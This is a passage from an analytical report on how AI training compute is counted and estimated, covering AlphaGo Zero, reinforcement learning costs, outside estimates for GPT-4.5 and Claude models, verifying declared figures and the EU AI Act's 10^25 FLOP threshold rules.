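| Test games between versions | 90 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 |
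| Updates | 4.3 billion | 7.0 × 10^19 |

Counting only the training examples would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The parameter formula gives an even lower estimate if each position counts as one token, because it also leaves out the reuse of parameters in convolutions, as it does for ADM. The result is 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP, about 130,000 times too low.

AlphaGo Zero used test games to choose which version of the network would produce the training data. After every 1,000 updates, the newest version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if the newest version won more than 55 per cent of them. These games took about 20 times as much computation as the updates, although none of their positions were used for training.

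The self-play figure is probably somewhat too high. After each move, the program keeps the still-relevant part of the search tree, and if the 1,600 simulations include those it kept, each move needs fewer new passes. Simulations that reach the end of a game don't need the network, because the rules determine the winner. In a second, longer run, the program also kept a table of positions it had already evaluated. But these savings would have to remove 99.7 per cent of the passes for self-play to take as little computation as the updates. Even if the average game had only 100 moves, self-play would still take about 180 times as much computation as the updates.

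Erben and colleagues estimate that one search takes 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and that training on the resulting position takes 10^11 FLOP. The search therefore takes 540 times as much computation, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than the two they report. Their figures fit the larger network from DeepMind's second run, which lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Under the same assumptions about game length and search, that run took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

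How well this larger network plays depends on search as well as training compute. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

### The chips missing from the paper

Silver and colleagues report that 64 GPUs performed the updates and that AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a machine with four TPUs. They don't give the number or type of chips used for self-play. Applying the hardware formula to the 64 GPUs alone gives 192 GPU-days for the three-day run. This implies that the updates ran at about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, which is plausible for 2017. At that speed, self-play would have needed about 23,000 more GPUs.

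The paper says each search took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, the 980 million moves would have required about 1,500 searches running in parallel for three days. If each search ran on a four-TPU machine like the one used in the matches, self-play used about 6,000 TPUs.

### The same loop in language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically makes several attempts at each task. A program or another model scores them, and the updates make the better attempts more likely. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) rates each attempt by subtracting the average score for that task's attempts from its score, then dividing by their standard deviation. If all the attempts at a task get the same score, the model can learn little from them. A developer can leave such attempts out of the updates, but generating and scoring them has already used computation.

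A count of the operations therefore needs three terms:

C ≈ 2 × P × G + 2 × S × R + 6 × P × T

P is the number of active parameters in the model being trained, and S is the number in the scoring model. G is the number of tokens the trained model processes while making attempts, R the number the scoring model reads, and T the number used in updates. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a special case in which every attempt goes into the updates. A frozen copy of the model also reads every attempt, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. G, R and T are then equal, as are P and S, so the total is 10P per token, or 8P without the frozen copy.

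As an example, suppose a model with 8 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. That is 80 million tokens, ignoring the text of the tasks themselves. The table shows the compute in units of 10^18 FLOP:

| How the developer scores and uses the attempts | Generation | Scoring | Updates | Total | Total ÷ updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks them, and all are used | 1.3 | about 0 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
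| A program checks them, a frozen copy reads them, and all are used | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| A judge with 32 billion parameters reads them, and a quarter are used | 1.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

The parameter formula counts only the computation used for updates. In the first case it leaves out a quarter of the total, far less than for AlphaGo Zero, because a language model generates each token in a single pass. The first case is realistic for mathematics, where *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats the computation needed to check an answer as negligible. In the third case the formula leaves out 87 per cent.

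Harder tasks require longer attempts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a task at the limit of a leading model's ability could take more than a million generated tokens per attempt. If the attempt is graded only as a pass or a fail, the model gets less than one bit of information from it.

### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

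In a 2025 analysis with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. It argues that counting only pretraining and post-training (the later stages that refine the model) now omits important uses of compute: distillation, synthetic data and reward models.

Its example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. The 3 per cent figure assumes that the teacher already exists. Developing both from scratch takes at least 103 per cent of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT has 40 per cent fewer parameters than its teacher, so training it takes roughly 3.6 operations per token for each of the teacher's parameters. Running the teacher on the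 same text takes another two.

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic training text for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took compute equal to about 25 per cent of phi-4's pretraining budget. It calls this a relatively extreme case, but newer figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, are higher. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate that generating and filtering Olmo 3's synthetic data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 for all the final training runs. The two kinds of work ran on different chips, so the ratio of operations could be quite different from the ratio of emissions.

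Developers train reward models to score attempts. Epoch AI notes that this can involve generating millions of answers, but gives no figure for the compute. Its own estimates add up the compute for pretraining and post-training but leave out synthetic data.

Epoch AI also argues that an operation in one stage of training can improve a model more than an operation in another. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77 per cent, and Epoch AI believes the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Training may explain only part of the gain, because o1 also uses more computation before answering.

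### How much reinforcement learning takes

Epoch AI's other example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, and Epoch AI estimates that this took one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 3.75 per cent, or 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips.

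A share of one-fifth is hard to reconcile with 100,000 GPU-hours. One-fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so each GPU would have had to run at 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly twice its 16-bit peak and 93 per cent of its 8-bit peak. The 3.75 per cent is a share of GPU-hours, and the share of operations may be even lower. A lower share strengthens Epoch AI's argument, because the gain in mathematics would have taken even less computation than Epoch AI assumed.

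More recent disclosures differ widely:

| Model | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Other listed training (accelerator-hours) | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-language model, October 2026 | 763 | about 52,500 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | 2.7 million | 3.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 97,000 | 1.1 million | 8% |
| Beam | 7.1 million | at most 4.1 million | at least 63% |
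| CantoneseLLM v2, both sizes | 1,697 | 585 | 74% |

The first row comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). The figure for Olmo includes a short stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. Cheng and colleagues give 327 hours in their text for the stages before reinforcement learning, but the stages in their summary table add up to 585 hours, 302 of them on TPUs.

The Indian-language and Cantonese projects both continued training existing models, so their accelerator hours exclude the original pretraining. The Cantonese models started from Alibaba's Qwen3. Reinforcement learning took most of that project's accelerator time but was a tiny part of the total computation used to produce the finished models.

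Beam is different because Reflection AI pretrained the model itself and still used more chip time for reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has also reported that its Composer 1.5 took more compute in post-training than its base model took in pretraining, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew, which gives developers one reason to shift compute towards it.

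More reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles the models solved on the first try. But for the larger models, it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 tries, and extra pretraining often helped more.

### Why GPU-hours catch more

The main technical advantage of counting GPU-hours is that the count includes all work on the developer's own chips, whether they perform updates, generate attempts, run a judge or produce synthetic data. The parameter formula needs a separate term for each kind of work, and an outsider may not know that a term is missing. If DeepMind had published the chip-days for self-play, readers could have seen that the 64 GPUs were a minor part of the system.

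Erben and colleagues write that hardware estimates "typically capture all computation" and can serve as an upper bound. The bound is useful even without a utilisation figure, as the check on DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows, but it is often far above the true number of operations because chips use little of their peak performance while generating text. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and the chips must read its parameters from memory again for every new token.

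Some attempts also take much longer than others. In the main run for the larger Cantonese model, attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. Generation took 87 per cent of the time, although it needed at most about a quarter of the operations.

The run made 300 updates with 192 attempts each, which came to about 213 million tokens. At 8P FLOP per token, where P is the 3 billion active parameters, that is 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. The run's 1,223 GPU-hours could have supplied 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP at the H100's usual 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 0.1 per cent. An estimate from GPU-hours that assumed the usual 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would be several hundred times too high.

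Olmo 3 32B Think shows the same problem on a larger scale. Morrison and colleagues report that the chips performing updates were idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for new attempts. The updates covered 18.7 billion tokens. If the model generated about the same number, generation and updates together would have taken 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4 per cent of what the chips could have done in 97,000 hours. Utilisation would be higher if the developers discarded many attempts, but the published count doesn't include those tokens.

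For ordinary reinforcement learning on text, a token count for each kind of work gives a better estimate of the operations than GPU-hours with a default utilisation. GPU-hours are more useful for finding work that nobody has listed, so a regulator with access to the developer's records could use both.

### Work on other companies' chips

GPU-hours undercount training compute when a developer pays another company to run a model. Erben and colleagues describe a training method in which a strong outside model, such as GPT-4o, scores each answer for usefulness. The scoring happens on the other company's chips, so it doesn't appear in the developer's GPU-hours. The developer knows how many tokens it bought, but it can't apply the parameter formula unless the other company discloses the model's active parameter count.

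The GPU-hour count also leaves out computation inherited from earlier models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that started from one anyone can download, and proposes building later generations on the results. Each generation's GPU-hours would then cover only the latest round of training.

### Hours that cannot be divided by purpose

A cluster's total hours can also overstate the compute used in a model's final training runs. Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data, but only 1.49 million went into the final runs, so the total overstates them by a factor of 5.6. The other 82 per cent of the hours went into experiments, failed runs and other development. For reinforcement learning, the development share was 91 to 93 per cent.

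Epoch AI finds that research generally uses chips less fully than final training runs do. Experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Multiplying the total by a final run's utilisation would therefore make the error in the estimated number of operations even larger.

Developers who separate their hours by type of work differ in what they include. Cheng and colleagues list 775 GPU-hours of failed attempts separately from the 1,697 for the reinforcement learning that produced their models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves out retries, discarded runs and the computation used to translate training data, but its hours for long texts include starting up the cluster and recovering from failures. The EU AI Act sets its own rules for which of this work counts, and a developer can apply them only if it recorded what each job was for.

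## GPT-4.5 and Claude, estimated from outside

OpenAI has not published a parameter count, a token count or chip-hours for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Anthropic publishes none of these for its Claude models. Outsiders have to estimate the inputs to both formulas from satellite images, news reports, prices and test scores. They can rarely check the results, but in December 2026 Anthropic stated an upper limit for most of the Claude models it had released that year.

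### GPT-4.5, from its cluster and its dates

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run as part of a study of OpenAI's spending in 2024. It had better evidence about the chips and dates than about the number of operations, so it used these inputs, with the 10th and 90th percentiles as the low and high values:

| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate |
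| Days of training | 90 | 165 | The run probably began in May and ended in September |
| Rent per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 | Market prices of about $2 |

The low values give 3.6 million chip-days and the high values give 16.5 million, 4.6 times as many. Assuming H100s run at the usual 30 to 50 per cent of their 16-bit peak, that is 9.2 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a 7.6-fold range. Training in 8-bit could double the upper figure.

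The chips, days and utilisation are unlikely to be all at the low end or all at the high end of their ranges. If the three are independent, and the 30 to 50 per cent range for utilisation also runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the 80 per cent interval narrows to about 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 therefore very probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

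The number of chips is the least certain input. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, images of that site would miss part of the run. The images also can't show whether the Goodyear chips were doing other work at the same time.

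Prices give a rough check on the estimate from the cluster. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for its smaller GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, which Lockwood thinks probably reflects the model's size. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If GPT-4.5 had 10 to 15 times as many active parameters and trained on the same amount of text, it would have taken 1 to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This agrees with the cluster estimate, but prices also include a profit margin, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens either model was trained on.

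The middle of the cluster estimate is about $390 million in rent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a pretraining cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5 in its main argument, but a footnote gives an expected cost slightly below the $500 million or so spent on xAI's Grok 4. The two figures differ by roughly a factor of two. At $2 an hour, $200 million would rent 4.2 million chip-days, close to the bottom of the cluster estimate's range.

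### When there is no cluster to count

For most undisclosed models, outsiders have less information. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's video generator Sora Turbo took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a hundredfold range. It assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models took additional compute equal to 1 to 30 per cent of that used for the models they were built on.

Test scores can identify models that may have passed a training compute threshold. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for scores at least as high as that of the lowest-scoring model known to be above that threshold. For Chinese developers, it searched two China-focused leaderboards for models that outscored ones known to be just below the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's training compute.

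When Epoch AI can't estimate a model's training compute from hardware or from parameter and token counts, it infers the compute from the model's scores on many benchmarks and any other evidence about the developer's chips. For leading models of 2024, it based the comparison only on models trained at least about as efficiently as the Llama 3 family. Including older, less efficient models would have raised the estimates, since those models needed more operations to reach the same score.

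This method can put two models in the wrong order. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. An estimate from these scores would give o3 more training compute. But Epoch AI believes o3 took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Its estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so o3 would be below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the midpoint of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

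Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database by their margin of error at 90 per cent confidence. The true value may differ by a factor of three either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about its chips and training time. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP covers a range from about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27, which is too wide to show whether a model is above a legal threshold.

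### Anthropic's statement about Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, gave outsiders a figure to compare their estimates with. Both were lead authors on the 2020 paper that popularised the parameter formula. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

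*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish made the same points on the social network X and later clarified there that the totals include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can take more chip time than pretraining, as it did for Beam.

Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a total for any model, named the models below the threshold, or explained how Anthropic counts compute. If a multiply-add is counted as one operation instead of two, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP becomes 7.5 × 10^25. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data or run teacher models.

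It is also uncertain how Anthropic counts training compute for a model built by training an earlier one further. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss to three decimal places, 0.279, so they may share a pretrained base. If newer Claude models also share a base, counting only the latest round of training would give a much lower figure than including the base, as Epoch AI does.

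"Most" also allows exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models are the most likely ones. The statement doesn't cover the three internal models Anthropic had not released, including its strongest.

### How the outside estimates compare

The few dated estimates for named Claude models don't all err in the same direction:

| Subject | Source and date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, March 2025 | below 10^26 |
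| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Epoch AI, September 2025 | below about 6 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 series | Nesov, before the statement | 3 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 series | Nesov, 5 December 2026 | about 7 × 10^25 |
| Leading frontier models in general | Sacks, 30 November 2026 | about 10^27 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Kaplan, 4 December 2026 | below 10^26 |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first row comes from a correction that Anthropic sent to Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. Willison (2025) quotes the correction, which said that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and that future models would be much bigger. If the cost was $20 million to $50 million, that would have bought 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit at the rents and utilisation used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's limit is consistent with this range, so its estimate for this model was not obviously too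 high.

The estimates for the Opus 4 series come from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong and commented on the post by backslashN. Nesov used the model's price and a likely profit margin to estimate what a token costs Anthropic to produce. From that cost and an assumption about how efficiently the chips run, he estimated the number of active parameters. He then applied a rule for tokens per parameter to estimate the training compute.

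Nesov had been assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the parameter formula. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov lowered these to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Lowering the parameter count halves the estimate, because it reduces both the computation per token and the number of tokens, and lowering the token ratio halves it again. To keep the profit margin plausible with a smaller model, Nesov also had to assume that the chips run less efficiently when serving users, at perhaps 40 per cent of their capacity instead of 60 to 70 per cent.

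Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised estimate doesn't confirm it. Both sets of assumptions were believable, which shows how much such an estimate can vary with the inputs chosen. Nesov also reads the statement as compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave the highest figure, 10^27, while arguing against a proposed legal threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was speaking of leading models in general, so the figure could be right for some companies' largest runs, but it is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic also had an interest in the debate, since it was campaigning for the lower threshold that Sacks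 opposed.

Epoch AI recorded xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, most of Anthropic's 2026 models can't be among them. Epoch AI does not appear to have replied to the statement by 5 December.

### Why an estimate can come out too high

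Anthropic hasn't explained which inputs outsiders got wrong. A wide margin of error alone would make estimates too low about as often as too high, so a consistent overestimate suggests that outsiders shared a mistaken assumption.

An estimate based on cluster size may wrongly assume that the whole cluster trained one model. If 50,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they performed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit. If half of them were serving users or running experiments, training the model used 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster's size and the dates therefore don't establish whether training exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

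Estimating training compute from a company's budget leads to larger errors, because a single run can be a small share of spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about 13 times the middle estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

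The assumed number format can change an estimate by a factor of two. In an earlier estimate, Nesov assumed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series in 8-bit on about 50,000 H100s, but the revised estimate is based on 16-bit training on about 25,000. Half as many chips, each running at half the speed, would perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

Extrapolating from past trends can also give wrong estimates. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100 times with each earlier full generation of GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. But reasoning training let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, and the company lacked the time and chips to apply it to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI expected the old trend to resume with GPT-6.

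Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If so, an estimate based on test scores will be too high whenever a developer's methods are better than those behind the comparison models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would still matter, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

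### Checking a declared figure

Anthropic's statement raises the question of how anyone could verify it. Erben and colleagues write that a developer could avoid legal duties either by declaring a training run but understating its compute, or by not declaring the run at all. For declared runs, they propose comparing the results of the two formulas. A developer that expects to cross the threshold would tell the regulator the types and numbers of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation and number format, the dataset size, and the shortest and longest planned training times.

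Suppose a developer declares Nesov's revised figures, 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens, and has records of 25,000 H100s running for 90 days. The parameter formula gives 38 per cent of the operations the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak, which is a normal utilisation. If the records showed 100,000 chips, the utilisation would be 9 per cent and the regulator would have reason to ask questions. A low result doesn't prove that the developer understated its compute, because reinforcement learning can keep chips occupied for long periods with few operations, as the Cantonese models' 0.1 per cent utilisation shows.

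The comparison is most useful when the chip-hours come from someone other than the developer. A company that rents out chips must know how many a customer used, and for how long, to send a bill. Erben and colleagues point out that such a company can potentially verify usage without seeing proprietary information. The parameter and token counts of an unreleased model exist only in the developer's files. This is the main argument for using chip-hours in verification, although they are often the less accurate measure of operations.

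Electricity use provides further evidence. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An H100, rated at 700 watts, therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts. GPT-4.5's 40,000 to 100,000 chips would have drawn 55 to 138 megawatts, which a grid operator could confirm.

Not every developer has outside billing records. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, some developers mainly rent their chips, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI typically receive capacity from their parent companies. Those parent companies have the same reason as the developers to understate the compute used.

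Even an honest provider may not know what a customer's chips were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording each job's GPU-hours, chip type, model, data and purpose. Auditors would check the entries, and the company would publish the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. They think a determined company could cheat this basic system too easily. With additional auditing, they argue, the error could stay at about 6 per cent even if a company were determined to cheat.

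The proposal is to measure how a company divides its compute, but an auditor could use the same records to add up the hours spent on one model. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company already reports how it allocates compute and plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures. Those evaluators might be able to check the statement about 10^26 FLOP.

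### Smaller runs are harder to notice

None of these checks works on a run that nobody declares. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters to address this problem. Monitoring depends on the assumption that dangerous models need many chips, which Anthropic's statement makes less certain.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, drawing roughly 45 megawatts. The same run takes 14,300 of the newer GB300 chips, which Reflection AI used for Beam. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100s and 4.5 megawatts for 90 days, or half as many chips for 180 days.

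A developer could also hide a run inside a large, well-known data centre, because satellite images would show the same buildings whether or not the run took place. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expects Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per GPT-4-sized run, the Wisconsin site could then complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a day.

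龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* that Anthropic itself has argued that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that a country or company that secretly broke a pause could gain the lead. backslashN sees the new figures as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help secret projects. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as hoped.

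Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to a third. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. If those guesses are right, a secret project would need tens of thousands of H100s for three months, which inspectors might well find. A second threefold improvement would reduce the number of H100s to about 11,000.

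## The EU AI Act and what counts towards 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act imposes extra safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually identified by training compute above 10^25 FLOP. A developer near that threshold first has to decide which operations to count, and this can change the total more than the choice between the parameter and hardware formulas.

### The legal text

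Article 51 places a general-purpose model in a "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold as technology advances, and can add benchmarks or other indicators. It can also place a model below the threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

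Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as covering activities and methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The parameter formula, applied to a pretraining run, counts only the first of these.

Other parts of the Act also use weaker measures of training compute. Recital 98 describes general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters and being trained on a large amount of data. Annex XI requires providers (the companies that develop models and offer them under their own names) to document the number of parameters, the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model, including the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. It also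 lets the Commission estimate training compute from a combination of estimated cost, time and energy use.

None of these figures triggers the presumption. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below the threshold despite its 671 billion parameters, but the Commission could still consider the parameter count when deciding whether to designate it.

The energy provisions can also become circular, because Annex XI lets a provider that doesn't know its model's energy use estimate it from the computational resources used, and Annex XIII allows compute to be estimated from energy use. An energy figure is an independent check on compute only if it was metered.

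Cost is no easier to use. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, but it would be about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. They also estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, so a fixed cost threshold would allow twice the compute after a little over two years. There is also no standard for whether to include costs such as salaries and experiments.

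### Crossing the line and contesting it

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute, even after release, because any later training it does counts as part of the same model.

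The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses its exemptions from some documentation duties. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

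A provider may argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its training compute. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises including the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples. Safeguards aren't a valid reason for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

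The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case against the extra duties than one at 10^26. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must comply from the moment the model met the legal test. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and impose a fine.

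### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

The rules on counting and the annex on small models are both in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which can be downloaded from a page dated 18 July 2025. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

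The guidelines use training compute instead of recital 98's parameter count because compute combines the number of parameters and training examples in one figure. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which is more than 800 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla used. Recital 98's size threshold and the Commission's criterion therefore agree only for small models with very long training, like those in the annex.

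The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, which is a narrow task, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold covers only operations that contribute directly to parameter updates, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers cumulative compute. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore take a model over the higher threshold but not the lower one.

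### The counting rules

Providers may use either formula, or any other method, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

The Commission's version of the parameter formula uses the total number of parameters, but applies only to some large dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider has to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. The guidelines don't state whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, although the 6 in the parameter formula implies two. An image-generator developer who counted it as one, as Peebles and Xie did, would report half as much compute.

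The Commission allows the hardware formula to use an average peak performance for clusters with different chips. This can introduce an error when the chips' utilisation also differs. If half the chips are A100s at 50 per cent utilisation and half are H100s at 30 per cent, multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a total that is 15 per cent too high, which is half the permitted margin. Calculating each type separately avoids this error.

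As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training parameters that the developer later merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
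| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
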